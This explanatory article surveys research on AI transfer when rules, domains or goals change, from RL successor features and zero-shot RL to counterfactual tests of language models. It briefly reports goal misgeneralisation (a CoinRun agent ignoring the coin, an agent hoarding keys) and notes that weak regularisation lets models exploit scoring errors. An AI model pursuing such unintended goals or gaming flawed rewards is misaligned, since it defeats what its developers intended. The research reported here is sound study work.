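# Can AI systems apply learned rules in unfamiliar domains when the goal changes?

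## What it means for a rule, a domain or a goal to change

In machine learning, transfer means that a system performs better on a new task because of what it learned on an earlier one. In one demanding form, a system learns how something works while pursuing one goal, then has to apply that knowledge to unfamiliar material while pursuing another. People do this routinely. A courier who has learned a city's one-way streets by delivering parcels can use the same knowledge to plan a sightseeing tour. Researchers have looked for similar flexibility in AI systems, first in small programs that learn by trial and error in simulated worlds, and later in large language models, the text-trained systems behind chatbots and software agents.

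A new task can differ from an old one in its rules, domain or goal, and confusing these makes results easy to misread. A rule is a regularity in what follows from what, such as how a game piece moves or what a card is worth. A domain is the kind of material a task involves, including its objects, notation and setting. A goal is what counts as success in the task.

### The parts of a task

The standard formal description of a task comes from reinforcement learning (RL), in which a system tries actions and an algorithm adjusts it towards those that earn reward. In *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) write a task as a tuple M = (S, A, R, T, p). S is the set of states the task can be in, and A is the set of actions. The transition function T(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that state s′ follows when the system takes action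 a in state s. The reward function R(s, a, s′) gives the reward for that step, and p gives the probabilities of the starting states. A policy maps each state to a choice of action, and training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward. In these terms, the rules belong to T and to the limits on which actions are legal, the goal is R, and the domain is what S, A and the system's observations consist of.

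In noughts and crosses, a state is the board together with whose turn it is, an action is marking an empty square, and T adds the mark and passes the turn. R gives +1 for completing a line of three, −1 when the opponent does so, and 0 for a draw. Each part can change while the others stay the same.

In one game, two players take turns choosing numbers from 1 to 9, with no repeats, and the first to hold three numbers that add up to 15 wins. If the numbers are arranged in a three-by-three magic square, the winning triples are exactly the winning lines in noughts and crosses. The number game has no grid or marks, so the domain is new, but the rules and the goal have the same structure. The goal changes if noughts and crosses is played on the usual board but whoever completes a line loses, which game theorists call the misère version. *Move first, and become unbeatable* (Pan, 2022) analyses this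 version and a further variant that changes a rule as well. In that variant both players write crosses, and whoever completes a line of three still loses. The first player can guarantee a draw when the players use separate marks, but can force a win when they share one.

Experiments have rarely changed the goal alone. Kirk and colleagues catalogued 55 environments for testing whether a policy works on new versions of a task without further training. Of these, 42 varied the states, 29 the observations, 20 the reward and 19 the transition function. One environment varied only the transition function, and none varied only the reward. A designer who varies the reward must also decide how to convey the change to the system, which makes such environments harder to build.

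### One position under two goals

In the position below it is noughts' turn.

```
 .  O  O
 .  X  .
 X  X  .
```

Much of what a player knows about the ordinary game carries over to the misère one. The same four squares are open. Noughts are one mark short of completing the top row, crosses are one mark short of completing the bottom row, and a player who can spot this in one game can spot it in the other. But taking the top-left square, which wins the ordinary game for noughts immediately, loses the misère game immediately, because the reward for every finished board has changed sign.

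Reversing that single judgement is not enough to play well. In the ordinary game, a player with no win available would have to take the bottom-right square to block the bottom row. In the misère game, crosses cannot safely take that square, so noughts help crosses by taking it. Crosses then reply on the middle-left, and both remaining squares complete a line of noughts. The middle-right square fails to the same reply, so only the middle-left holds the draw. A player who had learned only "do not complete the line" would avoid the top-left but could still lose with two of the other three moves. Finding the right move requires looking ahead again, using the same procedure as before (try a move, try the replies, score the endings, work back) with only the scores for the endings changed.

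Pan finds that the centre is the only opening that saves the first player from losing the misère game, provided that the player then answers each move on the square directly opposite. A player hoping to avoid lines might stay out of the centre, because it lies on four lines, while a corner lies on three and the middle of an edge on two. The centre is also a strong opening in the ordinary game, so a system that plays there out of habit gets the first move right without having adapted to the new goal.

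The opponent also plays for the new goal, which complicates the distinction between changing the goal and changing the rules. Kirk and colleagues note that one can model other players as part of the transition function. A new goal for both sides would then also change the "rules" that each side faces. Treating the opponent as a second player separates the two kinds of change.

### Training objectives and the goals in prompts

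When a program learns one game by trial and error, the reward in training and the goal of the game are usually the same. For a language model, the training objective differs from what people want the model to do. The training objective is the quantity that training raises or lowers by changing the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Developers fix this objective before anyone uses the model. In the first and longest stage of training, the objective is to predict the next piece of text. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, Zhao (2026) points out that this differs from what people want of a deployed assistant, and later stages are meant to narrow the difference.

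Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) further trains a model to imitate example answers. Developers collect prompts with good responses and adjust the model's weights to make those responses more probable. The training objective does not separate the reason an answer is right from its wording.

In RL, the model produces its own answers and receives a score, or reward, for each. The reward may come from an automatic check or a second model trained on people's preferences between pairs of answers. In the preference-based form that Zhao describes, training maximises the expected reward minus β times a measure of how far the model has drifted from a reference version of itself. The smaller β is, the further the model can move from its earlier behaviour to gain reward, including reward that comes from errors in the scoring.

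In-context adaptation changes a model's behaviour without changing its weights. The change comes from what the model reads or does during the task, such as an instruction, worked examples or the record of its moves so far. Zhao compares a few examples in a prompt to a tiny dataset for the new task. They can convey a local rule or a labelling convention, but they can also mislead the model if they are ambiguous or unrepresentative.

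A user who types "completing a line loses" does not change the training objective. The model receives the new goal as text and has to act on it with the weights it already has, unless somebody trains it again. Some research methods do not fully separate training from use. *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts test-time training, which adjusts a model on the inputs it meets in use, with systems that keep the model fixed and add search, tools and checks on its answers.

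### Whether the system knows about the change

A policy whose only input is the board cannot play both versions of noughts and crosses well, because the position above requires different moves in each. It also needs some indication of which goal applies. Kirk and colleagues make the general point that, where rewards vary, a system often needs such an indication before a single policy can succeed in every version. Three conditions differ in how much indication the system gets, and they test different abilities.

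When the change is announced, the system reads the new rule or goal and has to apply it despite any conflicting habits from training. Most tests of language models on altered versions of familiar tasks work this way.

When a change comes without warning, the system must first notice it. If a referee starts scoring completed lines as losses after the tenth game and tells nobody, the player's only evidence is a defeat where they expected a win. A player who keeps completing lines after several such defeats shows perseveration, continuing to follow an old rule or goal after feedback shows that it no longer holds. Rules can also change without warning. In *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025), physical properties such as gravity or friction differ from one episode to the next while the reward stays fixed, and the agent has to infer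 the difference from how its surroundings respond. This is an easier test than a change in mid-episode, because the properties stay constant within each episode.

When nobody has stated the goal, the system has to infer it from the consequences of its own actions rather than revise an earlier definition of success. Researchers gave language models this task in 2026, using games with no instructions.

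A single task can mix the conditions, as a driverless car shows. In Kirk and colleagues' account, the destination is part of the reward and is given to the car. The road surface is part of the transition function, and the car may have to infer it from how the car handles.

### Out of distribution, relative to what

Machine-learning researchers call an input out of distribution when it is unlike the examples a system trained on. The term means little unless we specify how the input differs. Zhao separates covariate shift, where the inputs change but the right response to each stays the same, from concept shift, where the right response itself changes. A new domain mostly involves covariate shift. A new goal is concept shift if the system sees only the board and isn't told the goal. If the prompt states the goal, the goal becomes part of the input, and the difficulty is partly that the instructions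 are unfamiliar.

Training data alone cannot guarantee success under every shift. Zhao proves this briefly with two tasks that agree on everything in training but require opposite answers elsewhere. A learner with only the training data must fail on at least one of them, so success in a new setting always depends on some assumption about how that setting relates to the old one. If every training game of noughts and crosses ended in a draw, for instance, the learner's rewards would not distinguish the ordinary game from the misère version.

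Experimenters who control a model's training data can say exactly what is new to it. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) trained a small model from scratch, letter by letter, on machine-written children's stories that should contain essentially no spelling mistakes, then introduced misspellings. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025), a model had to infer linear functions from examples in its prompt. Each function corresponded to a direction in space, and training covered only the directions within a chosen angle of a fixed axis, where 180 degrees would cover them all. Once the angle reached about 120 degrees, the model performed well in every direction, including those left out of training. This is clean evidence that in-context adaptation can extend past its training range, though linear functions are far simpler than language.

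Nobody outside the companies can run that kind of check on most commercial models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on what they disclose. The average score fell to about 41 out of 100, from 58 a year earlier, and training data was among the most opaque subjects. Multi-stage training adds another difficulty because, as Wang and colleagues observe, an input can be familiar from one stage and unfamiliar from another. For example, a coding request in an odd format may resemble plenty of text from the first stage but nothing in the fine-tuning examples. A model that fails on such a request could have the relevant knowledge but struggle to follow the instructions.

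### What a fair test needs

A low score on an altered task is hard to interpret without a score on the original, because the system may be bad at both. Kirk and colleagues define the generalisation gap as performance on the training versions minus that on the test versions, and they warn against relying on it alone. A player who moves at random has a gap of about zero despite having no skill. The gap may also be uninformative when the two reward functions are not comparable, which is always a risk when the goal changes. Moving first is an advantage in ordinary noughts and crosses, but Pan considers it a disadvantage in the misère game, because the first player has to place five marks and the opponent only four. A system that always moves first could therefore win less often after the change even if it is just as skilled. Comparing each score with that of the best possible play, or of a player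 who learned the new version from the start, helps to distinguish a harder game from a failure of transfer.

A fair test must also check that the system understood the new rule. For noughts and crosses, a tester can show finished boards and ask who won, or ask which moves are legal. Wrong answers suggest that the system misread the instruction. If it answers correctly but still loses the game, the problem lies in its planning or old habits. If the change is meant to be a surprise, the tester has to ask these questions after play to avoid revealing it.

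The remaining requirement is to guard against contamination, which occurs when test items or close variants of them appear in the training data. *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* (Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues, 2024) describes a finding by Li and Flanigan that ChatGPT did surprisingly well on benchmarks published before its release and much worse on later ones. Developers' disclosures rarely settle whether a model was trained on test items. Wan and colleagues found no company that adequately reports how much its training data overlaps with its tests.

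One way to keep a model from recalling answers is to generate new questions. *TTT-Bench* (2025) uses a program to produce new positions with verifiable answers for four relatives of noughts and crosses, but the model may still know the games themselves well. Changing the rules makes the game itself less familiar. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2025) and *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (2025) each use 121 variants, the first with human participants and the second with language models. The variants include a ten-by-ten board on which diagonal lines do not count and a four-by-four board on which three in a row loses. Variants like these test a commercial model better than the plain misère game, because that game and the mirroring strategy that holds a draw in it have been in print for years.

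## Learners trained on one reward and given another, 2017 to 2023

Many reinforcement learners use action values to choose their actions. The action value Q(s, a) is the total reward a system can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its usual policy. In this total, a reward t steps away is multiplied by γ to the power t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. The system learns to estimate these totals from experience and takes the action with the highest estimate.

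Suppose a fruit-picking robot stands at a fork in an orchard. If it goes left, it will pick 3 red apples and 1 green one over the rest of its run, after discounting. If it goes right, it will pick 1 red and 2 green. Red apples earn one point each and green ones nothing, so the robot learns a value of 3 for left and 1 for right. The owner then changes the reward, but not the orchard, so that each green apple earns two points and each red one loses a point. The correct values are now −1 for left and 3 for right. The robot cannot work these out from the old values, because a left-hand path with 3 red apples and 10 green would also have had a value of 3. It has to learn its values again by trial and error.

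### Successor features

The remedy is to store what will happen separately from what it is worth. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, a DeepMind paper published the following year, assume that the reward for each step has the form

r(s, a, s′) = φ(s, a, s′) · w

Here φ is a list of numbers, called features, that describe what happened in the step, such as how many red and green apples the robot picked. The list w gives the worth of each feature, and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. A new goal is a new w. Writing φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ for the features of successive steps, the action value becomes

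Q(s, a) = E[φ₁·w + γ φ₂·w + γ² φ₃·w + …] = E[φ₁ + γ φ₂ + γ² φ₃ + …] · w = ψ(s, a) · w

where E stands for the expected value under the policy. The weights come out of the expectation because they are the same at every step. What remains, ψ, is the list of expected feature totals, which Barreto and colleagues call the successor features. A system can learn ψ with the same algorithms that learn action values, treating each feature in turn as if it were the reward.

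For the robot at the fork, ψ is (3, 1) for left and (1, 2) for right.

| Action | ψ (red, green) | Value under w = (1, 0) | Value under w = (−1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | (3, 1) | 3 | −1 |
| Right | (1, 2) | 1 | 3 |

Left scores higher under the first goal, 3 to 1, and right scores higher under the second, 3 to −1. Switching goals takes two multiplications and an addition for each action, with no new learning. If nobody tells the robot the new weights, it can estimate them by fitting a line to the rewards it receives, which is usually far easier than relearning the values.

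A system trained on several goals will have several policies, each with its own ψ. Given a new w, it can compute the value of every action under every stored policy and take the action with the highest value. Barreto and colleagues call this generalised policy improvement. They prove that, if the stored values are exact, the resulting behaviour is at least as good under the new goal as any stored policy. It can be better than all of them, because the system may use one policy's values in some situations and another's elsewhere.

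A second theorem limits how far this behaviour can fall short of the best possible. With exact values, the shortfall is at most 2/(1 − γ) times the largest size of φ times the distance between the new w and the nearest w for which the system already has an optimal policy. So a system should do well on a goal that resembles an old one, but the theorem gives no information about a reversed goal. Any policy's total is always between plus and minus 1/(1 − γ) times the largest size of φ times the length of w, so the theorem adds information only when the distance to the nearest old goal is smaller than the length of the new w. In the orchard, the distance is about 2.8 and the length about 2.2. Switching from winning to losing reverses every weight, so the new w is twice its own length away from the old one.

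The experiments changed only the reward. None of the 55 environments in Kirk and colleagues' survey did this. In the first experiment, an agent crossed four connected rooms to reach a target area and could pick up three kinds of object on the way. Each of the 250 tasks lasted 20,000 steps and gave each kind of object a newly drawn reward between −1 and 1. Agents with successor features earned on average more than twice as much reward as an agent that reused old policies by another method, which in turn earned about twice as much as an agent with ordinary action values. In the second experiment, a simulated two-jointed arm trained on 4 of 12 target positions, and its performance on the other 8 also improved.

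### Goals the features cannot express

The robot's two features count red and green apples. If the owner begins to pay only for unbruised apples, no choice of w expresses the new goal, because neither feature measures bruising. Barreto and colleagues point out that their equation can in principle express any reward, since the reward itself can be added as a feature. But then whoever builds the features has to anticipate the goal. The robot arm's designers did so by giving it 12 features that measured its distance to each of the 12 targets, including the 8 it never trained on. A follow-up by Barreto and others, *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2019), extended the performance guarantees to goals that no combination of the features expresses exactly.

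The stored totals also depend on the old policies. Suppose the right-hand path passes a gate into a grove full of green apples, which the robot never entered when it was looking for red ones. Its stored total of 2 green apples is correct for its old behavior but far too low now that it should enter the grove. The robot would correctly turn right at the fork but then walk past the gate, and it would need further learning to correct this.

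A change in the rules does more damage than a change in the reward. Lehnert and colleagues (2017), in *Advantages and Limitations of using Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, stress that successor features depend on the transition dynamics as well as on the policy. If a fence now blocks the left-hand path, the entry (3, 1) is wrong, and no new w can correct it. The weights are still correct because each apple is worth the same as before. Barreto and colleagues note that a system needs to relearn only the part that has changed, which here is ψ. The robot has to learn ψ again by trial and error.

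Work on zero-shot RL has mainly addressed the first of these limits. In zero-shot RL, a system is trained before anyone specifies a reward, then tested on a new one without further training. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a common version in which the system learns from a fixed record of transitions, with no rewards and no chance to experiment. The leading method is the forward-backward representation, which Touati and Ollivier introduced in 2021. It starts from the successor measure M, the expected discounted time that a policy will spend in each possible state, which in effect gives every state its own feature. For any reward that depends only on the state, the action value is the time in each state multiplied by that state's reward, summed over all states.

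Most worlds have too many states for such a list, so the method approximates M by the product of two learned functions. The forward function F summarises where a policy will go from a given state and action, and the backward function B summarises each state as a possible destination. A code z, a short list of numbers, selects one policy from a large family. Once a reward r is given, the system averages r(s) times B(s) over a sample of states and uses the result as z. *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that a few samples with known rewards are enough for this step, but that learning from a fixed dataset can cause errors when the method extrapolates beyond it.

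Designers no longer have to choose the features by hand, but the learned features can still fail to express a goal. In *Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the final step is a linear regression of the new reward onto the learned features B, which discards any part of the reward outside their span. The training also involves goals. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) classes the method as "pseudo reward-free" because it needs task codes during training, and in *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (2026) each code corresponds to a particular reward built from B, so the system in effect practises on many machine-made goals.

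Two papers from February 2026 describe ways to improve the policy chosen in this way. *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* analyses the forward-backward method, derives a simpler one from the analysis, and notes that ordinary RL can fine-tune the policy afterwards. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* adds a search through the family of policies once the reward is known. The successor measure still depends on fixed dynamics. Work such as *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination* studies the complementary case, where gravity or friction varies and the reward stays fixed.

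### Losing on purpose

These methods need the new goal as a set of weights or as rewards for sample states, whereas people can work from an instruction such as "try to lose". Lampinen and McClelland (2020), in *Transforming task representations to perform novel tasks*, built a neural network that handles such changes of goal by learning how one task relates to another.

The network represents each task as a list of numbers, which it computes from examples of play or from a short description. A second component uses this list to set the connection weights of the part that plays the game, so changing the list changes the behaviour. Lampinen and McClelland use the term "meta-mapping" for a transformation that turns the list for one task into the list for another. To learn the meta-mapping "lose", the network trains on games it has played both to win and to lose, such as blackjack, and learns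 to produce the list for losing from the list for winning. It can then apply the same transformation to a game it has been trained only to win.

In the card experiment, a player received two cards and placed a bet, which it won if its hand beat the opponent's. There were five games, including a simple form of poker. Each could be altered in three ways, one of which was to reward losing. Combining the alterations gave eight versions of each game, or 40 tasks in all. The network trained on 36 tasks, all except the four versions of poker that rewarded losing. Playing those four well requires inverting the usual strategy and betting high on weak hands.

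The network had been close to perfect at ordinary poker. On its first attempt to lose at poker, it earned 85% of what a perfect player would have earned (95% confidence interval 79% to 90%). Nineteen people who learned the ordinary game and were then told to lose earned 64% of the maximum both before and after the switch. The network scored higher than the people, but its performance fell after the switch, while their average did not. The people had also practised only one of the games, while the network had practised losing at the other four.

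A version of the network without meta-mapping, which received only a verbal description of each task, fell to chance when asked to lose at poker. The difference was larger in a second experiment, where an agent moved around a small grid and either picked up coloured objects or pushed them off the edge. In training, red objects always earned a reward and blue ones a penalty, but the agent practised the other four colour pairs with the rewards both ways round. Lampinen and McClelland then reversed red and blue. With meta-mapping from examples, the agent earned 88% of the possible reward for picking up and 72% for pushing off. With descriptions alone, it scored −93% and −80%, meaning it kept collecting and pushing the red objects almost as efficiently as before. The language component was a small network trained only on these tasks, so the result does not carry over to large language models,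 which learn from far more text.

With meta-mapping, the network met a goal that contradicted everything it had done in that game, but the cards and the form of the bets stayed the same. Lampinen and McClelland acknowledge that their domains are small, and that somebody has to arrange the training so that it includes the relationship between tasks. In a simpler experiment with polynomials, they went further and held out whole transformations, such as particular ways of permuting the variables. Given examples of an unseen transformation, the network reached a normalised score of 85.5% on new polynomials, compared with 89.0% for transformations it had practised.

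### Billions of goals and rules

DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team tackled the same problem on a far larger scale in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023). The team trained an agent called AdA in XLand 2.0, a simulated three-dimensional world of coloured cubes, spheres and other objects. Every task combines a layout, a goal and a set of production rules. The goal is a condition on the state of the world, and the agent receives it in coded form. A production rule removes objects and creates others when some condition holds. For instance, bringing a yellow sphere near a black cube might replace both with a purple cube. The designers can show the agent these rules, hide them, or hide parts of them.

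AdA gets several attempts at each task. The world resets between attempts, but the agent keeps its memory, so it can learn from a failed first attempt. Training across many tasks rewards the agent for using its memory in this way, an approach known as meta-reinforcement learning. The weights are fixed during testing, so any improvement from one attempt to the next is in-context adaptation. The largest training pool held 25 billion tasks, and an automatic procedure kept selecting those that were neither too easy nor too hard for the agent at its current level.

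The team tested AdA on 1,000 generated tasks held out from training and on 30 hand-designed single-player tasks. With extra attempts, AdA's score rose on more than 80% of the generated tasks. In one hand-designed task, where combining the wrong pair of objects destroys them, AdA tried different combinations until it came across the solution, then carried it out faster on later attempts. Human players of the hand-designed tasks improved at a similar rate. The players reported lag in the controls, so their absolute scores are harder to compare with AdA's.

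AdA's failures show how much it depended on its training tasks. It could not solve a task that people could, in which one object must be used to move another. The team notes that such situations are extremely rare in XLand. An agent trained on 200 million tasks instead of 25 billion also did worse on the test. AdA could handle new combinations of goals and rules because it had practised on an enormous number of other combinations of the same parts. Its goal also changed only between tasks, so it never had to switch goals partway through one.

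### The coin at the end of the level

AdA receives its goal as an input, but an agent trained on a single reward does not, and its training may fit several goals equally well. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of the screen and runs past obstacles and enemies to a coin. The coin gives a reward of 10, the only reward in the game. In every training level the coin was at the far right, beside a wall, but for the test the experimenters put it in random places.

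The agent still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, so its skills had carried over to the new levels without the intended goal. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent earns little of the reward it was trained on because it acts competently in a way that fits some other reward. Their formal definition requires that the agent's test reward be low and that its behaviour be more probable if it is optimising some reward than if it is following an arbitrary, unoptimised policy. The second condition excludes agents that simply act incompetently.

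Strictly speaking, the goal never changed in this experiment, since the coin was always worth 10 and only its position was new. Successor features help explain the result if one feature stands for touching the coin and another for reaching the right-hand end. The two always occur together in training, so the weights (10, 0), (0, 10) and (5, 5) all predict the training rewards perfectly. This is a case of Zhao's two tasks that agree everywhere in training and require opposite answers elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent learns whichever goal is easier, and running to the right is simpler than recognising a coin.

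The coin sometimes lies on the agent's route, so collecting it doesn't show that the agent was seeking it. In a replication, *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023), a standard trained agent collected the coin in 59.13% of levels with moved coins, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at staying alive.

In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, an agent earned rewards for opening chests, each of which used up one key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always scarce. When the experimenters reversed the ratio, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the surplus keys were worthless. It had learned to treat collecting keys as a goal in itself.

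A little more variety in training corrects the CoinRun error. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the result. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah and colleagues varied the coin's position only within the rightmost fifth of the level, and the agent then found coins anywhere. Such remedies require the designers to know which two things their training has failed to separate. The 2023 replication instead let the agent keep learning in the new levels without giving it any information about rewards there, and that agent pursued the coin. Researchers have since asked whether language models trained with RL learn the intended rule or a shortcut that earned the same reward.

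### Changing Monopoly without warning

In February 2019 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, announced a programme called Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON). In DARPA's *Teaching AI Systems to Adapt to Dynamic Environments* (2019), Ted Senator, who managed the programme, gave the example of a chess program whose game changes halfway through. The board might grow, rooks might begin to move like bishops, or the goal might become capturing all the opponent's pawns. The system would have to notice that something had changed, work out what, adapt its play, and update its model of the world. According to USC Viterbi's *Want to teach an AI novelty* (2020), the programme began in November 2019 and was due to run until 2023.

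One of its test games was Monopoly. Kejriwal and Thomas (2025) describe the evaluators' simulator in *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games*. It can add dice, rearrange the board or recolour properties during a series of games. A player may build houses on a property only after acquiring every property of its colour, so recolouring can change where players may build. If the expensive Boardwalk turns from blue to a lime green that no other property has, its owner can build on it at once. The rule is the same, and a player who has learned it, rather than a list of which properties go together, can take advantage of the change. Agents had to respond during play, without going offline to retrain.

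Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues (2021), in *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties*, describe their agent, which performed best in one round of evaluation. In each trial it played 100 games against three pre-programmed opponents, and at some point the evaluators introduced a single change that lasted for the remaining games. The agent, which did not use RL, looked one move ahead and scored each resulting position with a formula that explicitly included rents, dice probabilities and the sizes of colour groups. When it detected a change in one of these quantities, it replaced the old value with the new one.

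Before any change, the agent won 76% of its games. After the hardest changes that introduced new kinds of object or action, it won only 29%, while the best competing agent won 43%. A formula can accommodate a new rent more easily than a new kind of thing that it has no term for, just as successor features cannot assign value to something that no feature records. After the hardest changes to the layout and colour groups, the agent won 82% of its games, although it correctly detected the change in only 32% of trials. Evidently, some of these changes either did not require it to adapt or harmed the pre-programmed opponents more, but the win rate alone is not enough to tell which.

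Doctor, Kejriwal and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains*, list the programme's eight levels of novelty, which run from new objects up through rules, goals and events. The goals level covers the objectives of other agents in the environment, so Senator's example of a game with a new objective did not become a category of test. Gamage, Pinto and colleagues (2023), in *NovPhy*, applied the list to the video game Angry Birds, in which the player fires birds from a slingshot to knock out pigs. In the goals-level test, a current of air that used to push objects up now pushed them down. The player still had to knock out the pigs, so for the player this was a change in the rules. Human players adapted better and faster than any of the 11 programs tested, even though seven of the programs received a signal when the change occurred.

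### Hidden rules

SAIL-ON's evaluators made very different kinds of changes, and it was hard to say why one was more difficult than another. *The Game of Hidden Rules* (2022) introduced an environment that gives researchers finer control. Nine pieces of various shapes and colours lie on a six-by-six board with a bucket at each corner. The player has to clear the board by moving the pieces into the buckets, and a hidden rule determines which pieces each bucket accepts. The rule might assign each colour to its own bucket, or depend on a piece's position. *Comparing Reinforcement Learning and Human Learning using the Game of Hidden Rules* (2023) distinguishes stationary rules, which stay the same throughout play, from non-stationary rules, which change in a pattern over time, such as requiring the player to use the buckets in a fixed order.

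The player's only feedback is whether the board accepts a move, much as in the card-sorting tests that psychologists use. An accepted move earns 0 and a rejected one −1. The aim of clearing the board with few errors is the same under every rule, so the game complements the four-room experiment, where the rules were fixed and the reward varied. Rules and reward are less cleanly separated in formal terms here, because a new hidden rule changes both how the board responds to a move and which moves are penalized.

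In *Toward a Metrology for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Mathew, Wang and colleagues use the game to study transfer from one rule to another. They train agents on combinations and sequences of rules and compare two ways of describing the board. One gives separate maps of where each colour and each shape occurs, so the agent has to work out that "red" and "square" at the same position belong to one piece. The other lists each piece with its colour, shape and position. A rule about red squares may be easier to learn, or to carry over, when the input already treats a red square as a unit, so the comparison bears on the problem of features that cannot express a goal. A longer report, *AI Learning and Conceptual Transfer in the Game of Hidden Rules* (Mathew, Wang and colleagues, 2026), extends the experiments to compound rules and groups rules by their patterns of transfer. Agents in these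 experiments train further on the new rule, which is a less demanding test than AdA's adaptation with fixed weights.

The agents in these experiments received the current board, the six most recent boards on which they had made a successful move, and those moves. When Mathew and colleagues rebuilt the environment in a standard format that supplied only the current board, preliminary runs did not reproduce the earlier learning. The Adaptive Agents Team had found a similar limit in XLand, where agents with a plain recurrent memory failed to adapt and agents that could look back over stored experience succeeded. A single board does not show which rule is in force, so an agent that has to infer the rule during play needs some record of its earlier moves and their results.

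## Familiar tasks with altered rules, 2023 to 2026

Experimenters can change a rule for a large language model by writing the new one in the prompt. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) paired each of 11 tasks that language models handled well with a counterfactual version, in which one familiar condition no longer holds. It tested four commercial models from early 2023 on both versions: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2.

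One task was adding two-digit numbers in base 8, 9, 11 or 16 instead of base 10. To add 35 and 47 in base 9, we add 5 and 7 to get twelve, or one nine and three. We write 3, carry 1, and add 3, 4 and 1 to get 8, so the answer is 83, whereas in base 10 it would be 82. The procedure is the same except that we carry at nine instead of ten.

Wu and colleagues write a task as a function f_w(x), where x is the question and w is the conditions under which the model must answer it. A counterfactual task keeps f and changes w. In the chess task, x is a four-move opening, w is the starting position, and the answer is whether the moves are legal. The altered version swaps the knights and bishops, so White can no longer begin by moving a knight to f3 but can move one to g3, an illegal first move in ordinary chess. In another task, the model writes or runs programs in a version of Python that numbers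 list items from 1 instead of 0.

Each task also has a comprehension check, a much easier question whose answer depends on the new condition. For addition in base 9, the question is which number follows a given one, and for chess, it is where the knights and bishops start.

All four models did substantially worse on the altered tasks. On addition, some models' accuracy fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. GPT-4 usually passed the comprehension checks, so misread instructions do not explain most of its drop in accuracy. The weaker models failed the checks more often, which makes their results harder to interpret.

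### What a drop in score shows

A system with a general procedure for addition should add in base 9 as reliably as in base 10, while one that relies on stored facts about base 10 should do worse in base 9. If the two versions are equally hard and the model has understood the instruction, a lower score on the altered one is evidence of recitation. In tests by Wu and colleagues, models scored above chance on most altered tasks, and those that did well on the ordinary version of a task tended to do well on the altered one too. The researchers describe reasoning and reciting as lying on a continuum, and they do not conclude that the models only recite.

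The best evidence for recitation comes from comparing the altered conditions with one another. Bases 9 and 11 are closer to base 10 than bases 8 and 16 are, but 8 and 16 appear far more often in text because programmers often use them. All the models did better in 8 and 16 than in 9 and 11. Similarly, GPT-4 placed chords on a retuned guitar most accurately when the tuning was a popular alternative. How often a condition appears in text therefore seems to matter more than how far it departs from the usual one, at least in arithmetic.

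People also do worse on variants they have not practised, and few adults could add in base 9 as fast as in base 10. Wu and colleagues reply that people still have the competence, because they may slip when time is short but can usually get the right answer with time to think and revise. The experiment did not test this hypothesis. People in Lampinen and McClelland's card experiment scored as well after the goal switched to losing as before, but they had only just learned the game and had no long-standing habits to overcome. Wu and colleagues also gave GPT-4 up to 16 worked additions in the prompt, which narrowed the gap but left it large in bases 9, 11 and 16.

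The two versions may also differ in difficulty. Base 11 has an extra digit to keep track of. Another task was to give a particular note of a well-known melody in an unusual key. A musician might recall the note in the usual key and then transpose it, which takes two steps instead of one. Wu and colleagues acknowledge both problems and doubt that an objective measure of difficulty exists. They also point out that the gap could be larger for completely new conditions, since some of the altered ones probably appear in the training data.

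A model's score can also drop because it carries out a general procedure less reliably in unfamiliar conditions. If a model gets each step of a ten-step task right 99% of the time in the familiar version, it will complete about 90% of the tasks correctly. If its reliability falls to 95% per step in the altered version, it will complete only about 60%, even though it uses the same method. To distinguish this from recitation, a tester has to look at the errors. A reciting model gives the answer that was right under the old rule, while an unreliable one makes many kinds of mistakes.

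### When addition comes first

The expression 2 + 3 × 4 normally equals 14, because multiplication comes before addition. If a new rule puts addition first, it equals 5 × 4, or 20. A model that still answers 14 after reading the new rule has made the error we would expect from recitation.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, trained two small open models with RL on mathematics problems, then tested them using this rule and many others. The models were versions of Qwen2.5 with 3 billion and 7 billion weights. The researchers had a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rewrite test problems by replacing a mathematical rule in each with a false one and working out the new answer. The 7B model's score fell from 74.8% on the ordinary test to 41.2% on the altered problems, and the 3B model's fell from 64.2% to 36.0%.

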